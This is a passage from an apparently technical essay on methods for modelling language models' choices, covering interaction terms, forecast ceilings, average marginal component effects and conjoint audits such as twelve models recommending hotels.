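g = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0),

which is the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. With more factors, the formula continues with terms for triples, groups of four and so on.

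Seven yes/no factors give one constant, 7 main effects, 21 pairs, 35 triples, 35 groups of four, 21 of five, 7 of six and one of all seven. That makes 128 terms, one for each possible combination of the factors' values (2^7). Any function of the seven factors can therefore be written as a sum of these terms, even a table of random numbers. A researcher makes a testable claim only by saying that many of the terms are close to zero. An additive model keeps the constant and the 7 main effects and sets the other 120 terms to zero, while a model that also includes all the pairs keeps 29 terms.

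Factors with more levels need more terms. Freedman and Toni's four factors with three levels each allow 81 options, and the split has 1 constant, 8 terms for single factors, 24 for pairs, 32 for triples and 16 for all four. In the study of Hong Kong hotels by Reusens and colleagues, the 480 possible rooms would require 480 terms, twice as many as the 240 choices in the design, so an analyst could not estimate all of them without further assumptions.

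The size of a main effect also depends on how the analyst codes the factors. For the chooser who demands both breakfast and free cancellation, the formula with 0 and 1 is simply f = xy, with no main effects and an interaction of 1. If the analyst codes absent as −1 and present as 1, the same function becomes

f = 1/4 + x/4 + y/4 + xy/4

Now each main effect is an average over the two levels of the other factor. Going from −1 to 1 on breakfast changes the score by 0.5, which matches the weight from the earlier regression. So "breakfast has no main effect" and "breakfast has a main effect of 0.5" can both be true of the same chooser. When each feature appears in half the hotels, independently of the other, the last three terms contribute equally to the variance, which is why the best weighted sum explained two thirds of it.

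### How the scale creates and removes interactions

An interaction can also appear or disappear when an analyst changes the scale. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing a hotel are −2 without two extra features, and each feature adds 1 whether or not the other is present. The utility, meaning the score on the log-odds scale, is purely additive. But the first feature raises the probability of choice by 15 percentage points when the second is absent (from 11.9% to 26.9%) and by 23 points when it is present (from 26.9% to 50%).

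| Starting log-odds | First feature's effect without the second | First feature's effect with the second | Interaction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 15.0 | 23.1 | +8.1 |
| −1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 23.1 | 15.0 | −8.1 |

The same two features seem to reinforce each other when the hotel starts out unattractive compared with its rival, and to weaken each other when it starts out level. Only the slope of the logistic curve has changed. Conversely, if two features each raise the probability by 20 points, from 10% to 30% and then to 50%, they don't interact in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale the first adds 1.35 and the second only 0.85.

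Rankings allow even more freedom, because any increasing transformation of a score leaves the ranking unchanged. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years and a function of yearly consumption. Every pair of factors interacts in this product, but its logarithm is a sum and ranks lives in the same order as the product does.

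In this example, an analyst who asks the person to score each factor separately and then adds up the scores can rank lives wrongly, even though a correct additive score exists. Asked which quality is midway in value between 0.2 and 1, this person would naturally answer 0.6, which is correct for the product. For the additive score, the midpoint is 0.447.

No increasing transformation can remove an interaction that breaks independence or double cancellation. The traveller who wants exactly one of breakfast and free cancellation prefers a hotel with breakfast only when it lacks free cancellation, and this is true on every scale. Nor can any increasing transformation make the table of nine hotels additive. For milder interactions, the right scale depends on the question. A booking site that wants to know how many more bookings a feature will bring needs the effect in percentage points, and in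 the example above that effect depends on the other feature. Someone who asks whether the factors add up in the model's score should use log-odds.

### Why interactions are hard to detect

Suppose a model makes N separate accept-or-reject decisions, accepts about half the time, and each yes/no factor is present in half of the options. The analyst estimates a main effect by comparing two halves of the data, with a standard error of about 1/√N. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so the analyst estimates it by comparing four quarters of the data, with a standard error of about 2/√N. The analyst therefore needs four times as many decisions to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect.

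Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. If a factor adds 5 points when a second factor is absent and 15 when the second is present, its average effect is 10 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between 15 and 5, is also 10 points. Few pairs of factors depend on each other that strongly. The table shows how many decisions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. To have that chance, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error.

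| What the analyst wants to detect | Size in points | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 10 | about 780 |
| Interaction of two factors | 10 | about 3,100 |
| Interaction of two factors | 5 | about 12,500 |
| Interaction of three factors | 10 | about 12,500 |

Paired comparisons are somewhat more efficient because each choice involves two options, but the fourfold ratio remains. Searching many pairs of factors for interactions requires still more decisions. With 21 pairs and no real interactions, testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. A standard correction for this raises the number of decisions needed from 3,100 to roughly 6,000.

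Language models can answer far more questions than people will, so collecting this many decisions is practical. But at a temperature of zero, the decisions have to come from different prompts. If an analyst can read the log-odds directly, four prompts are enough to calculate the exact interaction between two features for one comparison. The analyst would still not know how much the interaction varies between comparisons.

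A small study that finds no significant interaction may have missed one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), a study of human choices, shows how to test properly for the absence of an interaction. In it, 1,919 job seekers each made eight choices between pairs of automated hiring systems with randomised features. A right to human review after a rejection raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points on average. If applicants want review only because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes.

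Wang and colleagues decided in advance that if a factor's effect changed by no more than 5 points in either direction as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, they would count the change as negligible. For review after a rejection, the whole 90% confidence interval lay within 3 points of zero. The interval for having a human involved in the decision itself extended beyond 5 points. Such a test needs a lot of data. The accept-or-reject design above would need more than about 4,300 decisions for the interval to fit within 5 points, even if the estimated interaction were exactly zero.

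### AND and OR terms over words

Recent work applies the same split to the words of a prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, treated each word in a multiple-choice question as a yes/no factor. A word is either visible or masked, which means that the researchers replace it with a neutral stand-in. A text of n words has 2^n masked versions, and for each version they recorded the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. The effect of a set S of words is

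I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in each set, and v(T) is the log-odds when only the words in T are visible. For two words, the sum is the formula for g above. I_S is the weight of an AND term, which counts only when all the words in S are visible. In the paper's example, "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together point to the meaning "beginner".

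An OR term counts when at least one of its words is visible. It captures redundancy, as when either of two words is enough to suggest the topic. OR terms can't express anything new, since "x or y" equals x + y − xy, but one OR term can replace several AND terms. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of term. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 to the log-odds that the next word would be "variation". In another, the presence of "fly" or "airspace" lowered the log-odds of "rules" by 0.53.

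Qin and colleagues prove that the AND terms reproduce the model's output exactly on all 2^n masked versions. They take this as a theoretical guarantee that the terms can serve as the patterns that make up the model's "internal logic". The theorem can't support that conclusion, because it proves only that 2^n outputs can be rewritten as 2^n other numbers without losing information. The same would be true if the outputs were random.

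The finding that a few terms suffice is more informative, because random outputs would need nearly all of them. One of Qin and colleagues' questions, about which animal does not lay eggs, has 13 words including the answer options. That gives 8,192 masked versions and, with an AND term and an OR term for every set of words, 16,384 terms. Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% or 5% of the terms came close to reproducing all the outputs. Lou and colleagues report 50 to 150 terms per prompt. The number is small partly because of the method, since there are twice as many terms as outputs and the researchers look for a division between AND and OR that leaves few large terms. It is also small because these models respond to masked text in a fairly simple way.

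Many of the terms are nevertheless unstable. Qin and colleagues changed the prompt's template in ways that should not matter, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In one case, the term for "lay" and "eggs" barely moved, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the term for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the new template changed the model's answer, about half of the large terms switched sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the large terms switched sign, more than doubled or shrank by more than half. Terms with many words were the least stable. Lou and colleagues found that the terms two models share mostly involve few words, while the terms they don't share largely cancel out.

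Words can interact even when the decision factors they express do not. Suppose a model's score for hotels is perfectly additive and free cancellation adds 0.3. If the model recognises this feature only when both "free" and "cancellation" are present, the split assigns 0.3 to the pair and nothing to either word alone, even though free cancellation doesn't interact with any other factor. An interaction between rating and price would involve at least the words and numbers that express both, so it would tend to show up in the longer terms, which are the least stable.

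Masking also measures something different from a conjoint experiment. Changing a price from $180 to $220 in a conjoint experiment compares two levels of a factor, whereas masking hides the price, and the model may react to the fact that it is missing.

Researchers can apply the same algebra to factors if they treat the whole phrase for each factor as one variable and swap one level for another instead of masking the phrase. For a hotel with seven two-level factors and a fixed rival, 128 prompts would then be enough to calculate all 128 terms on the log-odds scale. Those terms would be exact for that rival, order of presentation and wording. To find out which interactions persist, researchers would have to repeat this with other rivals, orders and wordings.

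## How well a weighted sum predicts a model's next choices

To test whether a weighted sum predicts a model's choices, an analyst fits the weights to some choices and then forecasts others. The success rate has to be compared with what other forecasts could achieve. Forecasting 80% of choices correctly is a poor result if a rule with no fitted weights does as well, but an excellent one if the model's choices are so inconsistent that no forecast could do much better.

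### Choices between drugs, policies and software

Freedman and Toni built 500 pairs of profiles, using 400 to fit the weights and 100 to test them. They presented each pair in all three themes (drugs, policies and software products). In the drug theme, for example, the language model had to choose the drug that would do most for patients over five years. The three-level factors were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one factor, which makes the choices harder to predict because it excludes the easy pairs, where one option is at least as good on every factor.

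Freedman and Toni put each problem to the model in four versions, changing the order of the factors and swapping which option came first, and asked each version three times. A model therefore gave 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing in each theme. They tested two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, and two open models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. They ran each model in two settings, one of which had it reason more before answering. They fitted a separate logistic formula, with four weights and a constant, for each of the 24 combinations of theme, model and setting.

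The table compares the formulas with two rules that need no fitting, equal weights and tallying (counting advantages).

| Theme | Fitted weights | Equal weights | Counting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 70.3% | 62.4% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Software | 80.0% | 68.7% | 63.9% |
| All | 80.4% | 69.2% | 63.4% |

The fitted weights clearly improve the predictions, though part of their lead over the two simple rules comes from ties. Both simple rules pick option A when the two options tie, which is the same as guessing at random because each option is A half the time. If the three levels were equally common, the options would tie in about 25% of these problems under equal weights and 36% under counting. Equal weights would then have been right on about 76% of the remaining problems.

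The averages also hide large differences between models. The formula matched 89.0% of GPT-5-mini's policy choices in the setting with more reasoning, but only 64.6% of the software choices made by Ministral's reasoning version. A low figure could mean that the formula misses a consistent pattern in the model's choices or that the model chooses erratically.

### The ceiling set by inconsistency

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that 55% accuracy would be striking for stock prices and very weak for the movement of planets. They propose to measure how much of the achievable improvement a model delivers:

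completeness = (E_baseline − E_model) / (E_baseline − E_best)

Each E is an error rate or average error. E_baseline is the error of a naive rule, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction from the recorded factors. When people stated what sure payment they would consider as good as a lottery, the leading theory was 95% complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38, because people disagreed widely about the same lotteries. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains that a model far from 100% complete may need a different formula, while a model close to 100% can improve only with new factors.

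We can estimate the ceiling on forecast accuracy from how often a chooser gives the same answer twice, but the two numbers aren't equal. Suppose a model picks drug P over drug Q in 84% of its answers to a problem. Always forecasting P is right 84% of the time, but two of the model's answers match only 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Similarly, if respondents choosing among three options repeat their own choices only 50% of the time, the best forecast could be right up to 67% of the time. Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, a manual for conjoint software, overlooks this difference when it suggests that a 50% success rate is about as good as possible if respondents repeat their choices 50% of the time.

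In Freedman and Toni's data, two answers to the same problem picked the same option 73.3% of the time across all versions and repeats. If the models were equally consistent on every problem, the best possible forecast would be right 84.1% of the time. If they always gave the same answer to some problems and chose at random on the rest, it would be right only 73.3% of the time. The ceiling for a formula that uses only the two profiles lies between these figures, so the 80.4% for Freedman and Toni's formula is close to it or above it. It could be above because the formula's constant captures position effects, which explain some of the inconsistency.

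With a ceiling of 84.1%, the formula is 89% complete against a coin-toss baseline and 75% complete against an equal-weights baseline. A completeness figure should therefore be reported with its baseline.

The formula is still incomplete. Freedman and Toni took the option a model chose most often in its twelve answers to a problem, and the formula predicted that option in 87.0% of cases. Using the most common answer removes much of the noise, so a complete formula should fail only on close calls. Some of the remaining 13% must be close calls, but we can't tell how many.

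In a separate test, the models chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, with six factors instead of four. The fitted formula matched 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's. When given the same choice again, GPT-5-mini picked the same plan 82.2% of the time and Qwen3-14B did so 86.1% of the time, so no formula could be expected to match more than about 90% and 93% of their choices, respectively.

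People are also inconsistent in such experiments. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in people's answers was effectively random (*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*).

### Does the formula lose anything by adding?

Freedman and Toni compared their linear formula with a curved formula and a lookup table, both of which are more flexible. The curved formula has separate weights for a one-level and a two-level advantage on each factor, so high against low need not count twice as much as high against medium. The lookup table has an entry for every combination of the four factor differences, so it allows any interaction between them. The linear formula matched 80.4% of the test choices, the curved formula 80.5% and the lookup table 80.6%.

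This is only weak evidence that interactions hardly matter, because the table had little data for detecting them. There are 464 combinations of differences that involve a trade-off, or 232 if we treat a problem and its mirror image as one, and only 400 training problems to cover them. Most of those problems have one of the common combinations. If the three levels were equally common, about 15% of the test problems would have a combination that never occurs in training, and another 20% would have one that occurs in a single training problem.

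For combinations with few data, the table leans on the curved formula. Its entry is

p = (k + λp_0) / (n + λ)

where k is the number of times the model chose A in n training answers, p_0 is the curved formula's prediction, and λ sets how much that prediction counts. When n is zero, the entry is simply p_0. A combination from one training problem has six answers for each order of the options. With λ = 20, one of the values that Freedman and Toni allowed, the curved formula would still supply 77% of the entry. Where the data are thin, then, the lookup table largely repeats the additive prediction that it is supposed to test.

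All three formulas also use only the difference between two levels. A chooser who refuses any drug with low safety would treat a choice between medium and low safety very differently from one between high and medium. The difference is one level in both cases, so even a lookup table with unlimited data would give them the same entry. The near-equal scores are therefore not evidence against such a rule.

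Counting correct forecasts also misses some differences between formulas, because an interaction that lowers a probability from 90% to 60% leaves the forecast unchanged. The negative log-likelihood is a stricter measure that penalises a formula for giving a low probability to the choice the model made. The linear formula scored 1.207, the curved one 1.195 and the table 1.204 (lower is better). The curve therefore helped slightly, but the table's extra freedom brought no further improvement.

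The choice of formula affects explanations more than predictions. In 7% of problems in the three main themes, the linear formula and the lookup table differed on which factor most strongly supported the predicted option.

A stronger test for interactions would leave some combinations of features out of the data used to fit the weights, then test the formula on those combinations. Suppose the data on the chooser who demands both breakfast and free cancellation include no hotel that offers both. The analyst sees only refusals, gives both features a weight of zero and correctly predicts every held-out choice from the same data. The formula would then wrongly predict that the chooser refuses a hotel that offers both. Freedman and Toni's test problems were new pairs, but most of them probably repeated combinations of differences from the training problems.

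A good fit is also more informative if the formula could easily have failed. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) measures this as "restrictiveness", which is high when a model fits made-up data badly. For people's valuations of lotteries, holding one parameter of a standard theory fixed raised its restrictiveness from 0.123 to 0.584, and the simpler version still predicted nearly as well as far more flexible methods. Freedman and Toni's formula, with its five fitted numbers, likewise rules out many patterns that a full lookup table would fit. But as Dawes showed, it can still approximate many rules that are not sums.

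### The factor a model names and the factor that fits

Freedman and Toni compared the factor identified as most important in a model's explanation with the fitted driver, the factor that most strongly supports the predicted option. The two matched in 61.0% of cases. When the model instead scored each factor in a separate conversation, its top-scoring factor matched the driver in 61.3% of cases. The choices implied by these scores were more consistent across repeats than the direct choices (83.8% agreement against 73.3%), but this did not bring the explanations closer to the fitted weights.

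A model that chose at random among the advantages of its preferred option would match the driver in roughly half of all cases, if the levels were equally common. This is higher than the 25% expected from guessing among all four factors, because an option may be better on only some of them. For example, if a drug is better only on safety, a model that picks it and names one of its advantages has to name safety. Against that baseline, 61% is a modest result. But some mismatches arise only because the formula predicted the wrong option, and then a model that names an advantage of the option it chose can't match.

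Freedman and Toni removed this second problem by finding the driver for the option the model actually chose. They then sorted the cases by how far the driver was ahead of the next factor. The model named a factor other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest leads, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches therefore occur when the top two factors are nearly tied. Part of the drop is automatic, though, because the lead tends to be largest when the chosen option has only one advantage to name.

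Two control versions of the drugs theme replaced durability with a factor that shouldn't matter, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named symmetry in 0.3% of cases and border thickness in 0.2%, and these were the fitted drivers in 1.6% and 1.1% of cases, respectively. So the models didn't name factors at random, and the regression rarely produced an implausible driver.

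The most direct evidence comes from removing factors. In three of the 24 combinations of theme, model and setting, Freedman and Toni deleted one factor at a time from the test problems and asked the models again. The named factor and the fitted driver differed in 314 cases. Deleting the fitted driver changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and deleting the named factor changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set the factor to medium for both options, the figures were 59.6% and 30.6%.

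Some of these choices would have changed anyway, since the models often give different answers to the same problem, but that applies to both figures. The gap of 23 to 29 points between them supports the causal claim that the fitted weights identified the factor the choice depended on better than the model's own statement did. However, the factors the models named were often relevant too, and three combinations are a small sample.

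### Estimates of medical risk

The same checks apply when a model gives a number instead of a choice. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients by drawing 20 risk factors, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, independently. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and repeated the question ten times per patient with each model. Linear regressions explained between 68.3% and 87.6% of the variance in the answers. In similar experiments, the range was 80.1% to 87.6% for stroke risk and 72.1% to 97.9% for lung function.

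Han and colleagues calculated these percentages on the same answers that they used to fit the weights, but with 21 weights and 200,000 answers per model, new patients of the same kind would have given almost the same figures. The percentages lack a ceiling. For numerical outcomes, *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), a study of how further training improves language models on individual problems, uses the same ceiling on correlations that applied to Hoffman's judge, the square root of the agreement between repeated results. The ten answers per patient allow this calculation. Without it, we can't say how much of the missing 12% to 32% comes from inconsistency and how much from faults in the formula.

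The formula certainly causes some of the error. The weights fitted to GPT-4 give a risk of about −12% for a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has none of the listed conditions, and has a blood pressure of 120/80 and ordinary blood values. Han and colleagues also describe a 64-year-old woman for whom the sample answers were all 9.5%. The formulas for the three models give her roughly 20%, 16% and 12%. A formula on the log-odds scale would at least have kept every risk between 0 and 100%.

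To show that the formulas are good enough to interpret, Han and colleagues tested them on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The GPT-4 formula ranked people by their later risk of heart attack or stroke slightly better than two standard medical calculators did. But this test measures how well the formula predicts patients' health, not how well it describes GPT-4. Goldberg's formulas likewise outperformed psychologists whose judgments they only partly described. Han and colleagues also claim as an advantage that the formulas gave smooth estimates in the kidney and lung experiments, where the models' direct answers clustered around particular values. Smoother estimates may be more useful to a doctor, but they describe the model's behavior less faithfully.

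The weights also seem to depend on what else the prompt contains. With all 20 factors, being male added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-4's estimate. With only eight, it added 13.5 points, while the effect of diabetes fell from 14.6 points to 10.8. Han and colleagues drew the factors independently, so just leaving some of them out of the regression could not have changed the weights this much.

Their most important finding came from asking models to estimate kidney function while randomly varying whether the prompt described the patient as Black or White. Describing the patient as Black raised the estimate by 15.3% for GPT-4, 22.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A medical equation from 2009 made a similar adjustment of 15.9%, which doctors have since abandoned as unfounded. Because race was randomized, these average causal effects would hold even if the rest of the formula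 fitted badly.

### The parts of a prompt

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, avoided the problem of inconsistent answers almost entirely by measuring token probabilities instead of collecting answers. They gave two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, the sum "3+2=" after 8,192 different introductions. Each introduction contained one of seven instructions or none, and any selection from five correct and five wrong worked examples. For each introduction, they divided the probability that the next token would be "5" by the probability of "5" without an introduction.

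Here the same prompt gives practically the same probability every time, so a formula could in principle explain close to 100% of the variance. Each factor is either present or absent, so no single factor can have a curved effect that a weighted sum would miss. A formula without interactions reached an adjusted R² (the share of variance explained, with a small correction for the number of weights) of 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B. Interactions between factors must therefore account for about a quarter of the variation. In Freedman and Toni's study, by contrast, much of the variation the formula didn't explain came from the models' own inconsistency.

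Lauziere and colleagues then let the examples interact in groups of up to four, which raised the figures to about 0.85 and 0.80 and recovered almost half of the missing variation for Mistral-7B but less than a fifth for GPT-OSS-20B. The formulas still left out interactions between instructions and examples, which probably explain much of the rest. The researchers scored every possible prompt for one arithmetic problem and held none out, so the results don't show whether the same weights would hold for another problem, such as "4+2=".

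The additive formula can be far off for the simplest prompt, the bare sum. That prompt's score is 1 by definition, but the formula's prediction, which is its fitted constant, is 1.604 for Mistral-7B and 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B. This happens because least squares fits the typical prompt, which has an instruction and about five examples, and the bare sum is only one of 8,192 prompts. The formula can also predict impossible probabilities. For GPT-OSS-20B, it puts the probability of "5" at about 106% after a correct instruction for addition and the five correct examples, and at about −28% after "Pretend you're a math expert" and the five wrong ones.

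The weights in Lauziere and colleagues' first formula correlate at 0.969 and 0.997 with Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each part contributes. The researchers regard this as validating the formula, but the two methods can agree closely even when the parts interact strongly. Both average the change in score from adding a part over many prompts, and they differ mainly in how they weight those prompts.

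Among the interactions that Lauziere and colleagues selected as most significant, most of those between two wrong examples were positive (11 of 14 for Mistral-7B and 7 of 9 for GPT-OSS-20B). This means a second wrong example usually did less damage than the first. The pattern may reflect how the models use examples, or it may only be an effect of the probability scale. Repeating the regression in log-odds would help to show which.

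## Average effects in conjoint experiments

When factors interact, the weights in a weighted sum are hard to interpret. Most conjoint experiments avoid this problem by reporting the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which doesn't assume that the factors add up. The AMCE is the average change in the probability that a chooser picks an option when one factor changes level. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced it in 2014 in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, a paper on surveys of voters.

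### How randomisation yields a causal average

Suppose we want the AMCE of raising a hotel's guest rating from 8 to 9. We take a hotel with a particular price and particular services, set it against a particular rival, and compare the probability that the model books it at each rating. Then we do the same for every other combination of hotel and rival and average the differences:

AMCE = Σ p(r) × [P(chosen | 9, r) − P(chosen | 8, r)]

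Here r is the combination of the hotel's other features and all the features of its rivals, and p(r) is the share of choices in which that combination occurs.

Nobody could do this calculation one combination at a time. In one of Hainmueller and colleagues' experiments, on candidates for US president, eight factors gave 186,624 possible candidates, and the 311 respondents judged only 3,466 profiles. But the researchers drew each factor's value independently, so candidates aged 36 and candidates aged 75 had, on average, the same mix of religions, incomes and opponents. The difference between the two groups' results therefore estimates the AMCE of being 75 rather than 36. Each of the six ages appeared in almost 600 profiles.

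This works even if the factors interact, because the difference in the square brackets then varies from one combination to another but still has an average. Hainmueller and colleagues stress that their method is "agnostic" about how respondents decide. Respondents may add up weighted factors, go through the factors one at a time or follow some other rule. Analysts usually calculate AMCEs with an ordinary linear regression, which has the form of a weighted sum. Molitor and colleagues show that, under independent randomisation, its coefficients equal the AMCEs even when the preferences are neither additive nor linear.

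Besides randomisation, the method assumes that earlier choices don't affect later ones. With a language model, researchers can guarantee this by starting a new conversation for each choice. The method also assumes that the order of the options makes no difference, which is false for many models. If researchers shuffle the order, the difference in choice rates is still a valid average over positions, but it may not describe any single position well. If a model always picks the first option, every AMCE except that of position is zero, and researchers learn nothing about its other preferences.

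### An average that describes no option

Suppose a bar raises the probability that a model books a hotel by 20 percentage points if the rooms are soundproofed and lowers it by 20 points if they are not. If a share q of hotels have soundproofed rooms, then

AMCE of a bar = 20q − 20(1 − q) = 40q − 20

The AMCE of a bar is 0 if half of the hotels are soundproofed, +12 if 80% are and −12 if 20% are, although the model follows the same rule throughout. Even when the AMCE is 0, adding a bar raises a soundproofed hotel's chances by 20 points and lowers any other hotel's by 20. The +12 is the average gain, in points, if hotels on a site where 80% are soundproofed added bars. It is wrong for each individual hotel, and an owner who knows whether the rooms are soundproofed needs the +20 or the −20. Similarly, for the chooser who demands both breakfast and free cancellation, breakfast's regression weight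 was 0.5, 0.9 or 0.1, depending on how common the two features were, and each of these weights is an AMCE.

An AMCE is therefore a causal effect, but it depends on both the decision rule and the set of options, whereas a weight in a formula is supposed to stay the same when the options change. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could exaggerate an effect, deliberately or not, by counting some combinations too heavily. They recommend counting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to, and always reporting the distribution used. An analyst with the original choices can recalculate the average for another market, as long as the experiment covered the combinations that occur there. In the bar example, an experiment in which half the hotels are soundproofed provides both the +20 and the −20, and weighting them 80 to 20 gives +12.

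### Interactions and their reference levels

The obvious remedy is to report interactions as well as averages. Researchers usually measure an interaction against a reference level of each factor, and Egami and Imai showed in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* (2019) that the choice of reference level affects which combinations appear special. The table illustrates this with the chooser who demands both breakfast and free cancellation. The middle columns give the usual interaction effect of each combination, and the last column gives what is left after subtracting the average effects of the two features, assuming half of all hotels offer each one.

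| The hotel offers | Reference: neither | Reference: both | After subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Breakfast only | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Free cancellation only | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | +0.25 |

When the reference is "neither", only hotels with both features seem to get something extra, but when it is "both", only hotels with neither do. The usual measure is always zero for any combination that includes a reference level, which is awkward for factors such as religion or hotel brand that have no natural reference level.

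Egami and Imai propose a measure based on the last column, which lists the best weighted sum's errors for this chooser. The differences between these errors don't depend on a reference level, but they do depend on the mix of options, as the AMCE does. If 90% of hotels offered each feature, the errors would be +0.81 for neither, −0.09 for one and +0.01 for both. The two measures always agree on whether there is any interaction, because if one is zero for every combination, so is the other.

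Both points follow from the arithmetic, so they apply to a single language model as much as to a population of voters. Egami and Imai's remark that such averages may be of little use to someone looking for the best combination also applies to both. A hotel that wants to know which of two possible listings a model would book more often should test those listings.

### Averages and majorities

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even if every respondent is rational. A positive AMCE for female candidates therefore doesn't establish that most voters prefer women, although political scientists often read it that way.

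In a hypothetical experiment, three travellers choose between pairs of hotels by take-the-best, using three yes/no factors. Every combination of factors is equally common, and the travellers toss a coin between identical hotels. Each traveller's most important factor then has an AMCE of 50 percentage points, the second 25 and the third 12.5. One traveller wants a swimming pool and considers it first. The other two prefer no pool but consider it last. The AMCE of a pool across all three is (50 − 12.5 − 12.5)/3, or about +8 points, although two of the three prefer hotels without one.

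Defenders of the AMCE reply that it is meant to measure a feature's effect on the expected share of the vote, not how many people prefer that feature. They argue that strong preferences should count for more in this measure because they decide more choices. Nearly everyone might prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal, without that preference deciding a single vote in a real election. Defenders add that ordinary conjoint data could hardly show what fraction of voters prefer each feature, since each person makes only a handful of choices. These replies justify the AMCE as a measure of vote share, but the criticism still applies when it is read as showing what a majority prefers. Wang and colleagues, for instance, caution readers of their hiring experiment that their averages are not majority preferences.

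A single language model is only one respondent, so its average effects can't misrepresent a majority of respondents. But a model answers under many wordings and on behalf of many kinds of user, and a factor's average effect can be positive even if the factor makes the model less likely to choose an option in most of those cases. When researchers pool several models, the average can also misrepresent the majority of models, just as it can with people in a survey. Researchers can solve this problem more easily than pollsters can, because each model will answer thousands of questions and they can calculate its effects separately.

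### An audit of twelve models choosing hotels

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, a study from June 2026, applied the method to hotel recommendations. In each choice, a model saw five invented hotels and recommended one. All were four-star hotels near the city centre, with names drawn from a pool of 40. The researchers independently randomised seven features and the order of the list:

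- a guest rating of 3.9, 4.3 or 4.7 out of 5
- 45, 420 or 2,100 reviews
- a latest review from 3 days or 11 months ago
- a price of $129, $189 or $249 a night
- chain or independent ownership
- an eco-certificate, or no mention of one
- a line saying that the management responds to reviews, or no such line

Each request came from a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who said that sustainability mattered to them. The main design used nine wordings for each traveller and 112 choices for each wording, which made 3,024 choices per model. The twelve models were four from Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three of Google's older Gemini models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four open models. The table gives the effects pooled over all twelve. Each list had five hotels, so a hotel's average chance of being recommended is 20%.

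| Change | Effect on the chance of a recommendation, in points |
|---|---|
| Rating 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 |
| Rating 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 |
| Price $189 instead of $129 | −21.4 |
| Price $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 |
| Recent review | +1.6 |
| Chain instead of independent | −1.8 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 |
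| Last place on the list instead of first | −3.7 |

All twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices. Management responses made practically no difference, and a test the researchers specified in advance ruled out an effect of 1.5 points or more in either direction. Rating and price had nearly equal effects, but this depends on the ranges the researchers chose. With prices up to $400, price would probably have had the larger effect.

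The pooled figures average over large differences between models. The effect of the eco-certificate ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points. List position hardly mattered for most models, but being listed first added about 26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If the twelve models count about equally, it accounts for roughly 2.2 of the 2.9 points by which the first position beat the average of the other positions, and the remaining eleven models average less than one point.

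Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give ratings and prices a lot of weight, as people do, but give eco-certificates too much. The study didn't show these hotels to people, so the comparison relies on how similar features ranked in earlier studies. A third of the requests also said that sustainability mattered, which raises the certificate's pooled effect. The certificate still had a substantial effect for the other two kinds of traveller, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on those requests.

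The effects were stable when the presentation changed. Across the nine wordings, the standard deviation of each effect was at most 1.5 points. Rewriting the hotel cards as search results shifted no effect by more than 1.3 points, and asking for the reason before the choice shifted none by more than 0.8. The invented hotel names had a small but statistically clear influence. The researchers assigned the names at random, so their influence does not bias the other effects.

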